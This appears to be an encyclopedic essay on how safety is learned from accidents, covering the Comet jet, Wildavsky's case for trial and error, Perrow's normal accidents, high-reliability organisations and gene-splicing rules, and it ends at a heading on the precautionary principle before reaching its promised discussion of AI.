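# Pace of technological change and learning safety by trial and error: aviation, nuclear power, drugs, software, finance and AI

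## How safety is learned from accidents

Many technologies became safe through trial and error. People used new aircraft, reactors, drugs and software. When some of these failed, investigators worked out why, and engineers or regulators made changes so that the same failure became less likely. This takes time, because somebody has to notice the fault and find its cause, and the remedy has to reach everyone who uses the technology. Where designs change quickly, the remedy may come too late to matter, because people have already moved to a new design with different faults. This problem has come up in aviation, nuclear power, medicine, software and finance, and it now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers replace their leading models within months.

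Aviation is the usual example of successfully learning safety from accidents. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the air-safety researcher Higgins puts the toll of civil flying since 1903 at about 185,000 deaths in more than 89,000 accidents, and a passenger's present risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. The case of the de Havilland Comet, an early British jet, shows the process step by step, including a point where it went badly wrong.

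### The Comet accidents

The Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. De Havilland began designing it in 1946, and British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) opened scheduled service on 2 May 1952. For its jet engines to be economical, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the day. The cabin had to be pressurised at that height, so it went through a cycle of pressurisation and depressurisation on every flight. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the difference between inside and outside pressure was about 50 per cent greater than in other airliners.

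That cycle matters because of metal fatigue. Metal that easily bears a load once can crack after bearing it thousands of times, and the higher the stress, the fewer repetitions it takes. De Havilland's engineers knew this, but in the early 1950s they, like everyone else, worried about fatigue mainly in wings. British rules required a proof test of the cabin at one and a third times the working pressure. De Havilland tested to twice the working pressure, believing, as the regulators did, that a cabin undamaged by the test would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, when specialists had begun to doubt this, the company pressurised one of its old test sections about 16,000 more times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. Its engineers found the result reassuring because the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life.

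By then one Comet had already broken up in the air, in a thunderstorm near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it. On 10 January 1954 a second Comet was climbing out of Rome in good weather when the captain of another airliner heard a message from its crew stop in mid-sentence. The Comet had broken up near the island of Elba, and 35 people died.

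BOAC grounded its Comets at once. A committee under Charles Abell, one of the airline's engineering managers, reviewed the possible causes, judged fire the most likely, and had the aircraft modified to guard against it and many other hazards. The committee considered fatigue mainly in the wing. The head of the Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness rules, wrote that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April, a Comet flying from Rome to Cairo broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. It broke up at about the same height and time after take-off as the Elba aircraft. The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

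The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, took over the investigation. On 18 April its director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin by pressurising it repeatedly. His staff put a Comet that had made 1,230 flights into a tank, filled both tank and cabin with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate each climb. They used water because a burst with air inside would have had the force of a 500-pound bomb and would probably have wrecked the evidence. After another 1,830 simulated flights, 3,060 in all, the cabin split from the corner of a window. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900, but nominally identical structures under high stress can differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine or more, so the three figures were reasonably consistent.

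To help find the missing wreckage, Farnborough's staff broke up scale models in the air to see where the pieces would fall, and the navy moved its search to a new stretch of sea. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows that covered radio aerials. The metal showed fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near a corner of one window. The court concluded that the first fracture occurred there, although popular accounts still blame the Comet's square passenger windows.

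The court's advisers thought de Havilland's strength test at least partly explained why the test section had lasted so much longer than the real aircraft. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches of skin. Farnborough's measurements pointed to about 43,000 at the very edge, against a breaking strength of about 65,000. When de Havilland loaded the test section to twice the working pressure to demonstrate the cabin's strength, the metal at the corners must have stretched permanently. From then on, the ordinary working pressure produced less stress there than in a new cabin, so the test section was more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, part of the US aviation regulator's library of accident lessons, treats this as the central mistake.

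The court reported on 1 February 1955 and found nobody negligent, because de Havilland had followed what was then good practice. The company promised thicker skin and redesigned windows. From July 1956, British airworthiness rules required manufacturers to run the fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests. The Comet returned to airline service in 1958 as a new model, the Comet 4.

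### The learning loop and what stops it

The Comet's history follows a loop of six steps: use, failure, detection, finding the cause, a fix, and spreading the fix to every operator. In the European Safety, Reliability and Data Association's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), the later steps are reporting, analysis, planning a correction, carrying it out and checking that it works, and a failure at any one of them undoes the learning.

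Early in 1954 BOAC and its advisers went straight from detecting a problem with the Comet to fixing it, without knowing the cause. They modified everything they could think of, and the only real test of the changes was to carry passengers again. A second Comet then crashed, killing 21 people. Farnborough turned to the cabin partly because the two accidents looked so alike, and partly because the modifications had ruled out many of the other explanations.

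Failures may be too rare to learn from. Large accidents bring money, attention and pressure for reform, but they seldom happen in most hazardous industries, and ESReDA points out that waiting for the next one is too dangerous. Airlines responded by looking for warning signs in ordinary operations. Higgins describes how the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of US industry, labour and government bodies, began in 1997 to search flight data and staff reports for trends that could lead to a crash, such as landing approaches that were becoming too fast or badly aligned.

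Detecting safety problems depends largely on people being willing to report them. Staff who fear blame keep quiet, and companies that fear lawsuits have reason to discourage reporting. Aviation therefore lets people report problems anonymously and without punishment.

Investigators need evidence to find the cause of an accident, and both Comets lost in 1954 fell into the sea with no survivors. The navy raised about 70 per cent of the Elba aircraft from a depth of about 130 to 180 metres, but the Naples aircraft sank in roughly 1,000 metres of water. The minister responsible told the House of Commons that the court could give no definite answer on the Naples accident because nobody could salvage the wreck (Hansard, 1955). The cause of the Calcutta accident is even less clear. Officially it has always been the storm, and the British court saw no good reason to doubt that Indian finding. Yet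 in March 1954 the chairman of Britain's Air Safety Board had warned that Calcutta and Elba might share a cause, and the FAA, while noting the official cause, counts all three accidents in one series of structural break-ups.

Organizations can also fail to use the evidence that incidents provide. *Efficient and Effective Learning for Safety from Incidents* (Lund University, 2012) found that incident reports lacked detail, analysis of them was very shallow, and the measures that followed came late and had little effect.

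Fixing the Comet also had drawbacks. A thicker skin makes an aircraft heavier, and de Havilland had kept the Comet light so that it could carry a paying load over a useful distance. The redesign kept the Comet out of airline service for four years, while Boeing and others brought out their own jets.

Spreading the fix is perhaps the easiest step to neglect. The Lund researchers found that organisations tended to solve a problem only at the place where the incident happened. OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, observes that most research has gone into analysing incidents, but somebody also has to pass the lessons on. Commercial secrecy makes this harder, because a company may not want its rivals to benefit from what it learned from its own incidents. The US airlines in the 1997 group dealt with this by agreeing not to compete on safety.

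### Measuring the loop

Accident rates help compare the safety of different technologies. The *accident rate* is the number of accidents divided by *exposure*, the amount of use in which accidents could happen. The Comet had flown almost 25,000 hours by April 1954, with two fatigue break-ups, or about one per 12,500 hours. Because this rate is based on only two events, it could easily be several times too high or too low.

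A *precursor* is a minor failure or near miss that shares its cause with a possible serious accident. According to the FAA, the Comet was so new that it had no precursors. That seems wrong, at least if laboratory failures count. In September 1953, four months before the Comet crash off Elba, de Havilland's test ended when a fatigue crack started at the corner of a window. The engineers saw the crack but drew the wrong conclusion. Collecting precursors does little good unless someone can identify the serious accidents that could have the same cause.

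*Step size* is how far a new design departs from designs people already have experience with. The Comet was a large step because it cruised twice as high as earlier airliners and its cabin was pressurised 50% more. A *generation* is a group of designs that share a basic technology, such as the early jet airliners with their pressurised metal cabins.

The *learning lag* is the time from when a hazard enters use until its cause is known and the fix is in place across the field. The Comet's lag was a little over four years if it ended with the British rule of July 1956. Roughly 20 months passed between the first passenger flight and the Elba accident, another eight before Farnborough reported the cause, and another 22 before the rule changed. The end point is debatable, since the grounding of April 1954 had already taken passengers out of danger and other manufacturers did not have to wait for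 a British rule. Still, the three parts call for different remedies. Better use of precursors would shorten the first, more money and skill for investigators would shorten the second, and quicker regulators would shorten the third.

A lesson helps only if people learn it while the designs it concerns, or similar ones, are still in use. If those designs stay in use for *T* years and the learning lag is *L* years, the lesson protects people for *T* − *L* years, and it protects nobody if *L* is as long as *T*. For the Comet, the lag was four years, which was short compared with the decades for which airlines went on flying pressurised metal cabins. The lesson was still relevant in 1988, when fatigue and failed bonding tore an 18-foot length of fuselage from an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737. That accident also suggests that the industry had not finished learning it.

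Faster change shortens *T*, but its effect on *L* is less clear. Investigators who keep meeting unfamiliar designs may need longer to find a cause. However, a technology that spreads quickly also builds up exposure quickly, so its faults may appear sooner.

Trial and error therefore works under three conditions. Errors must be survivable, so that enough people and institutions remain to learn from them and can bear the loss. The accidents of 1954 killed 56 people but left the airline, the laboratory and the flying public able to do better. Errors must also be visible. Nobody could overlook a missing airliner, but a fault that slightly raises the rate of a common misfortune can go unnoticed for years. Finally, the lesson must come in time, in the sense just given.

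People who accept this account still disagree about what to do when one of its conditions is in doubt. Some would rely on trial and error anyway, because they think most hazards are discovered only through use and a society with practice in recovering from failures will cope better with the next one. Others want to prevent errors in advance, as ESReDA does for high-hazard organisations. They could fairly say that de Havilland might have fatigue-tested a complete, unused cabin before carrying passengers. A third group would slow the pace of change, making each design only slightly different from the last and waiting to see how it performs before making the next.

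## The case for trial and error

The Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for trial and error. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that taking risks makes life safer in the long run, and that governments often add to danger by trying to prevent it. He opposed a rule he called *trial without error*, which forbids trying anything new without first guaranteeing that it will do no harm. In *Aaron Wildavsky*, a radio interview by Michael Phillips, he said that public policy already applied this rule to new chemicals.

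That was probably an exaggeration. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book and four others, the sociologist James Short (1990) found that most regulation falls between the extremes. US law forbade most food additives that cause cancer, for example, but zero risk proved impractical and a consensus formed around very strict controls instead. Wildavsky's argument also applies to regulation between the extremes, though. If forbidding trials does harm, a regulator who forbids half of them does some of that harm too.

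### Safety and danger in the same objects

Wildavsky began by observing that the same thing usually does both good and harm. Chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but without chlorine people would catch other diseases from the water. The economist John Semmens explains another of his examples, jogging, in FEE's *Book Review* (1989). A person is more likely to die during an hour of hard exercise than during an hour of rest, but people who exercise tend to live longer, so avoiding every dangerous hour could shorten a person's life.

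Regulators therefore can't just sort products into safe and dangerous ones and ban the dangerous ones. A ban also leads people to use substitutes. Walter Olson gives several examples in *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a favorable review of the book in Reason: without cyclamates, an artificial sweetener, people consume more saccharin; if opponents block nuclear power, utilities burn more coal; and if needless precautions raise air fares, more people drive. Olson gives no figures, so it is unclear how much danger each substitution adds.

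Trials also turn up benefits that nobody was looking for. Cyrus McCormick probably invented the mechanical reaper with farm output and profits in mind, but, as Wildavsky pointed out in *Wealthier Is Healthier* (1980), more food meant better nutrition and better health. A safety review of the reaper would have counted the injuries and could easily have missed the extra calories. Critics of slow drug approval complain about the same general problem, which is that the victims of a harmful product are visible, but nobody can name the people who would have lived if a regulator had not forbidden a useful one. Wildavsky admitted that this made his own case against higher medical spending impossible to prove, because nobody can find out what the lost opportunities would have brought.

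Wildavsky called the two strategies *anticipation*, the effort to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and *resilience*, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and to learn from them. *Risk and Safety*, an article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, sets out what each strategy needs. Anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how likely it is and which remedy works. Resilience requires resources that are useful for almost any purpose, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and competent organisations. AIDS was one of his examples. As far as he knew, nobody had foreseen it, so nobody could have prepared a remedy, but the United States had a strong biotechnology industry that could work on one.

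He also thought that a society stays stable only if some of its parts take risks and sometimes fail, which he called the *rule of sacrifice*. De Havilland, for example, lost its lead in jet airliners after the Comet accidents, but the accidents led to safer cabins in later airliners. Wildavsky used the rule to argue against government rescues of large firms, and against protecting so many groups that nobody is left to bear the losses that come with change. Short objects that this argument treats the question of who suffers and who benefits too lightly. The Comet accidents also killed passengers, who could not benefit from the safer cabins that followed.

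### Does wealth make people safer?

Much of resilience depends on money, and Wildavsky believed that money makes people safer even when they don't spend it on safety. He wrote that people in richer countries are healthier, have fewer accidents and live longer. The same is true of richer income groups within the United States, except at the very top. Richer people eat better, do less exhausting work and can pay for help. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) added that safety had risen along with industry and wealth throughout the century from 1870 to 1970. He and his reviewers liked to cite a calculation by the liability expert Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

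If that is right, an expensive safety rule can kill people by making them poorer. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) estimates that safety spending can be expected to raise the risk of death once it costs more than a threshold of between $83 million and $134 million per life saved, in 2019 dollars. In his review for Reason, Olson had suggested that a rule costing $50 million per life would probably do net harm. That is about $100 million in 2019 dollars, which is within that range. The argument from wealth therefore works only against extremely expensive safety rules, since a rule that costs $20 million per life saved is well below the threshold.

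The link between wealth and safety also seems to weaken among places that are already rich. Martin Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, notes that people in Utah live much longer than people in wealthier Nevada, and that infant mortality is higher in the United States than in most industrialised countries. Katzman accepts that growing wealth has made people safer on average but doubts that every further increase will. Short adds that some of the improvement came from governments that monitored public health, which is closer to anticipation than to resilience.

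### When Wildavsky would prevent harm in advance

Wildavsky didn't reject prevention altogether. He told Phillips that people should prevent a danger when they know what will happen, how and when it will happen, and what to do about it, provided that the remedy isn't worse than the disease. Public-health measures were his example. In the book, as Short reports, the choice depends on how predictable the danger is and how well people know what to do about it:

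| | People know what to do | People don't know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is predictable | Anticipation | Mostly resilience |
| The danger is hard to predict | Mostly resilience | Resilience |

He leaned towards resilience in the mixed cases because a preventive measure based on partial knowledge may do more harm than good, and may use up resources that would have improved health elsewhere.

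The Comet shows how hard it can be to use this table. With hindsight, the case belongs in the top left corner. De Havilland's engineers might have agreed, but said that their strength test had already dealt with the danger of fatigue. Somebody has to judge how predictable a danger is, and whether the remedy works, before anything has gone wrong, and people get those judgements wrong too.

The table also leaves out how bad the harm could be. A danger that might kill ten people falls in the same cell as one that might kill ten million if both are equally predictable and people know equally well what to do about them. Katzman considers severity and recommends anticipation for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic. This recommendation doesn't cover unfamiliar technologies with catastrophic consequences, which are the hardest case for everyone. Wildavsky had touched on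 severity nine years before the book, after an accident at a nuclear power station.

### The reply after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania overheated, and radioactive gas escaped. Wildavsky had written the article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and he expected people to cite the accident against it. He responded with *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident.

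He replied that a technology becomes safe through its errors. First models are rarely reliable and pioneers suffer the consequences, while later generations benefit from the corrections. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults stay uncorrected. He thought the steam engine would never have survived a demand for trial without error. He also thought a fair judgment of nuclear power had to compare it with the other energy sources that people could have within the next decade at a price they would pay.

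The letter is a polemic, but it makes important concessions. Wildavsky wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. He wanted to protect against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. For energy he recommended variety, so that the country could cope if any one source failed. He would even have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate the industry.

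Wildavsky's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks one accident is reason enough to abandon a technology, but it is less helpful in deciding whether reactors were getting safer. Any accident that people survive is compatible with the claim that they learn from accidents. Evidence against that claim would have to come from later years, if accidents continued at the same rate or the same faults recurred.

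### How the Wright brothers kept their errors small

Wildavsky advised people to sample the unknown "in small doses". In The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, describes how the Wright brothers did so. Before they began, Otto Lilienthal had made many successful glider flights, but he then lost control of a glider, fell and broke his neck. The Wrights decided that control was the main problem and that the engine could wait. Wilbur Wright wrote that if a pilot had proper control, an engine failure would mean only a slow descent and a safe landing.

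They therefore spent years on gliders. Sometimes they flew the glider from the ground like a kite, so that a crash would do little damage. When they went up themselves, they flew fairly low over the soft sand at Kitty Hawk. They also found that the published aerodynamic data were unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements.

The Wright brothers could learn some things only by building a machine and flying it, because no theory of the time adequately explained how to control one. In this way they developed wing warping (twisting the wings to control the aircraft) and a stabilizing tail. They also discovered the tail spin and learned to avoid it. Samuel Langley had a head start and more money, but he put power ahead of control, and his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River in his final experiment.

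The Wrights' precautions required only very general predictions. They expected to lose control sometimes, and they could see that a short fall onto sand would probably not kill them. They didn't need to know in advance why they would lose control. Wildavsky's table omits the possibility that people can limit the damage from an error they can't foresee. BOAC had no such limit on the damage when it put its modified Comets back into service.

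The Wrights' errors didn't stay small. In 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration flight, severely injuring himself and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Airlines took decades more to reach their present level of safety. Crawford also points out that the Wrights were lucky that the danger of falling out of the sky was obvious. Early X-ray technicians calibrated the machines with their bare hands, not knowing this was harmful, and many eventually had their hands amputated. The Wrights could fly low over soft sand to limit the harm from a crash, but people can't take similar precautions against a danger they don't suspect. Crawford doesn't claim that the Wrights' method would carry over directly to other fields, and names AI as one where it might not.

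### Errors that spread and errors that last

Trial and error works best when failures are independent. Wildavsky favoured backup systems and competing firms because they divide risk, but he noted in passing that this works only if a part and its backup fail independently, a condition Short calls critical. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. If the same cause always disables both, they fail together once in 100 times and the backup is useless. This is *correlated failure*, in which parts fail together from a common cause. Short, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow, thinks large and complex systems are especially prone to accidents when they are *tightly coupled*, meaning that a failure spreads faster than people can step in. The rule of sacrifice does not hold in such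 systems, because one failing part can bring down the whole.

Whether errors stay small also depends on who runs the trials. A company may profit from selling a product widely before anyone knows its faults, and from keeping quiet about them afterwards. Wildavsky trusted decentralised markets to correct mistakes. In reply, Short argues that companies' short-term interests have often conflicted with the kind of trial and error that improves safety, and is no more trusting of governments and unions.

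Some errors may be impossible to recover from. Short worries about damaging the biosphere beyond such a threshold. Katzman lists nuclear weapons, engineered microbes and chlorofluorocarbons (which damage the ozone layer) as technologies that a pessimist could say it is too early to judge. Wildavsky argued from the historical record that society had become safer despite a constant supply of new hazards, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far, since many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered. A long run of recoverable errors is also weak evidence about the chance of an unrecoverable one, because any society that can look back on its history has survived every error in it.

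Wildavsky had seen the difficulty ten years before his book, in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978). He and Weiner accepted that in a world where the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the harms from which they could not recover. But the disasters that people can imagine are potentially limitless, and a society could use up its resources guarding against ones that never come. They presented this as a choice between two ways of going wrong and did not say how to strike the balance.

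Wildavsky also argued in the 1979 letter that prevention can itself make a catastrophe more likely, because it concentrates decisions in large organisations that all respond in the same way and have already used up the resources they would need for recovery. He and Adam Wildavsky criticised the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible damage. They thought its supporters assume that the precautions won't harm anyone's health. Wildavsky told Phillips that even the greatest critics of releasing genetically engineered organisms thought a disaster unlikely. He said that nobody had even caught a cold from the work, and that it could soon help millions of people with genetic defects.

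These are good reasons not to try to prevent everything. They are much weaker reasons not to guard against a short list of plausible and irreversible disasters, which a society could do without ruining itself. Wildavsky seems to have accepted a list of this kind in 1979, when he wanted protection against the most dangerous evils. His answer on engineered organisms also understates the harm an unrecoverable error would do. Such an error would prevent all the later improvements that trial and error would have brought, which by his own account are enormous. Even a remote chance of it could therefore outweigh large benefits, depending on how remote it is. Wildavsky wrote in his letter, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." Nobody can learn the odds by waiting for the disaster, so any estimate has to come from theory or from smaller failures.

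## The case for preventing errors in advance

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), the political scientists Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse gave four reasons why people often can't deal with environmental hazards by trial and error. A trial may expose the whole planet, as when industry releases gases that damage the ozone layer. The harm may be irreversible or nearly so. Polluted groundwater, for example, can take centuries to recover. Evidence may also come late, as it did with the pesticide DDT, when scientists needed about 25 years to build a persuasive case against it. Finally, there may be too many hazards to watch. Americans were already using more than 60,000 chemicals commercially at the time.

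Morone and Woodhouse still thought regulators could learn from errors if they first made the errors smaller, but the sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic.

### Normal accidents

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators, so engineers add alarms and backups. Occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that the designers didn't anticipate, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. Perrow called this a *system accident*, and described it as "normal" because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it is rare.

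Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. According to his later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, four failures coincided there. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the emergency flow of cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and this made matters worse. More than half of the core melted, and all of it might have melted if somebody who arrived two hours into the accident hadn't seen what was wrong.

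Perrow thought that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect one another in ways that people don't expect or can't see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage of a process to warm another, for example, so a fault in one place can show up somewhere that seems unrelated. The opposite is a linear system, in which each step affects the next in an obvious way. The other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system the steps can't wait, their order is fixed, and there are few substitutes for a part that fails. Perrow combined the two properties in a grid:

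| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

In a nuclear plant, people may be unable to see a fault or stop the process in time. On an assembly line, they can do both. When a dam breaks, people understand what has happened but can't hold back the water. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a colleague can teach an absent lecturer's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

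Tight coupling and complexity also require opposite kinds of management. A failure that spreads quickly needs an immediate response directed from the top, but only the people closest to the equipment are likely to understand an unusual combination of small faults. Perrow saw no clear way to combine the two kinds of management.

Perrow's theory is a problem for both of Wildavsky's strategies. Engineers can't prevent every combination of failures in advance if nobody can foresee them, and society shouldn't wait to learn from a failure that could be catastrophic. Perrow therefore wanted society to abandon the systems with the greatest catastrophic potential, shrink them, or redesign them with simpler interactions and more slack. Redesign can change a system's position on the grid. Air traffic control, for instance, became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft apart in narrow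 lanes.

### Do safeguards make things worse?

Every safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. Besides the new safety device at Three Mile Island, Perrow's publisher cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The political scientist Scott Sagan went further and argued that backups may do more harm than good.

Whether safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent depends on how often each part fails. In the earlier example, a pump and its independent backup fail together once in 10,000 times. Suppose the switch connecting them has a fault that disables both pumps once in 1,000 times. The pair then fails about 11 times in 10,000. Ten of those failures come from the switch, which was added with the backup, but a single pump would have failed 100 times. Perrow's examples show that safeguards can cause accidents, but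 not that the safeguards caused more accidents than they prevented.

Testing removes some kinds of failure better than others. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, the risk analyst Woody Epstein drew on his colleague Herb Hecht's research into software failures. In a well-tested program, a disproportionate share of the remaining failures come from rare conditions, and these failures do more damage than the others. But Hecht also found that all the software that failed under three rare conditions failed, perhaps less severely, under two, and that three-quarters of the software that failed under two also failed under one. If nuclear plants behave the same way, as Epstein believed, many system accidents have precursors that people could find.

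Morone and Woodhouse recount that a problem similar to the one at Three Mile Island had appeared several years earlier at Davis-Besse, another American reactor, but the regulator apparently overlooked the report among the mass of other data it received. The earlier problem seems to have given some warning of the accident, even if Perrow is right that designers could not have predicted it from their drawings.

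The theory is also hard to test, because almost any safety record is compatible with accidents that are inevitable but rare. And it covers fewer accidents than one might expect. Perrow himself concluded that Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India were not system accidents, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a critique of Perrow and his main opponents by systems-safety researchers, calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic about what people can do. Perrow became less pessimistic on one point after 1 January 2000, when many computers were expected to mishandle the date. Some failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

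Bhopal does support a simpler argument for prevention. The leak killed thousands of people, and the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad but weren't, for reasons such as the wind direction or how few people lived nearby. Judging the American chemical industry by its deaths would have made it seem much safer than it was.

### Organisations that can't afford a first error

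In 1984, the year Perrow's book was published, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the physicist Gene Rochlin and the psychologist Karlene Roberts, all at Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to contradict it. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, scholars had assumed that groups learn by trial and error, so they were intrigued by groups in which "the first error was the last trial". The team studied air traffic control, a Californian utility's electricity grid, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and called them *high-reliability organisations*.

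The researchers watched the work in person. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* describes how La Porte, a former Marine Corps pilot, got the team places on two carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) considered flying from a carrier the most extreme of the activities they studied. The carriers did well without much of the long training, careful selection and stable teams that the utility and the air traffic controllers relied on. Rochlin and colleagues noted that the crew was young and largely inexperienced, and that half the officers changed every year. Little of the procedure was written down, and crews could practise with a new type of aircraft only at sea.

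The researchers attributed the good results to constant training, attention to safety at every level, and flexible authority. The best of these organisations had different chains of command for normal, busy and emergency periods. This may resolve Perrow's dilemma, since an organisation that can switch between central and local control doesn't have to choose one permanently.

The team picked organisations because they had good records, which seriously weakens the evidence, since other organisations may have had the same habits and failed. Perrow makes the reverse complaint about accident investigators, who blame whatever conditions they find at the wrecked plant without checking whether plants that had no accident have them too.

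Carriers also weren't always reliable. Flight Safety Australia reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are counts rather than rates, and a smaller fleet probably explains part of the fall, but the Navy clearly had many accidents to learn from. The carriers of the 1980s show that an organisation can keep errors very rare once it knows its work, but not that it can do so with a technology nobody has used before. Morone and Woodhouse made a similar objection to La Porte. They agreed that air traffic control was nearly free of error, but thought it an exception because the possible mistakes are limited and people know almost everything they need to about them.

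In 1993, Sagan tested which of the two theories better explained accidents and near misses at the organisations that handled US nuclear weapons, which had every reason to be careful. According to Perrow, his own theory explained them better. He says the organisations protected their own interests, so training was ineffective, people often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they did draw made things worse. Perrow is hardly a neutral judge, and a defender of high reliability could reply that none of the near misses led to an accidental nuclear war. But after the 17 chemical releases, it is difficult to treat the absence of a disaster as strong evidence.

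### Making errors small enough to learn from

Morone and Woodhouse asked why the United States had avoided catastrophe from civilian technologies. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming, and found that regulators had combined prevention with trial and error. The clearest example was the regulation of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another.

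In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg proposed to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues worried that an infected laboratory worker might start an epidemic, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to put off the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they did. A conference at Asilomar, California, drew up safety rules in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued a fuller version in June 1976.

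The rules banned six kinds of experiment, including any that deliberately released altered organisms into the environment. The containment required for other experiments depended on the hazard. Some needed laboratories with air locks and equipment to decontaminate the air. The more dangerous ones also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Like the Wright brothers' low flights over sand, these precautions limited the damage from mistakes that nobody could predict.

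Scientists then tested how dangerous the work was. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of the usual laboratory strain, and all the bacteria died within days. Researchers checked 64 laboratory workers for two years and never found the strain in their stools. The NIH also paid scientists to try to make a dangerous organism. They inserted the DNA of a virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, at a much lower rate than the virus itself would have. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment.

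Some critics thought the NIH relaxed its rules too fast. The one combination that made mice ill did so by a route that hadn't existed before gene splicing, and some strains could more easily colonise people taking antibiotics. The NIH also funded the research it was regulating. Morone and Woodhouse accepted that the testing could have been more thorough and the relaxation slower, but defended the order of the steps: protect against the worst case, test the most important uncertainties, watch what happens in practice, and then tighten or loosen the rules.

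Morone and Woodhouse's approach combines Wildavsky's two strategies. They wanted regulators to change the conditions where errors would be too severe for trial and error or would come to light too slowly. Containment limits the harm an error does. If results take too long, people can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it couldn't wait to see whether one method of enriching uranium would work.

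The success with gene splicing is weaker evidence than it looks. If the experiments were never very dangerous, almost any rules would have produced the same good record. The precautions did give researchers time to learn, at little risk, whether the experiments were dangerous. Unlike the atmosphere, which cannot be enclosed in a laboratory, gene splicing was also unusually easy to contain and test, as Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged.

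In nuclear power, it can be hard to check whether prevention has worked. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal. For a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, the goal implied that an accident killing one of them should happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and an accident killing ten no more than once in 100,000 years. An industry of 100 such reactors that exactly met the goal would have the smaller accident about once a century and the larger one about once in a thousand years. Regulators can't wait that long, so they have to estimate the chances from the failure rates of pumps, pipes and other parts. These estimates can miss the combinations of failures that worried Perrow.

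Regulators must also decide when to stop adding precautions. Morone and Woodhouse listed estimates that a reactor's containment building cost $4 million per life saved and that hydrogen recombiners, which remove explosive gas from a reactor, cost $3 billion. Even allowing for inflation, the containment building is far below Broughel and Viscusi's threshold of roughly $100 million, and the recombiners are far above it. Wildavsky's argument from wealth therefore counts against some nuclear precautions but not others.

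### The precautionary principle

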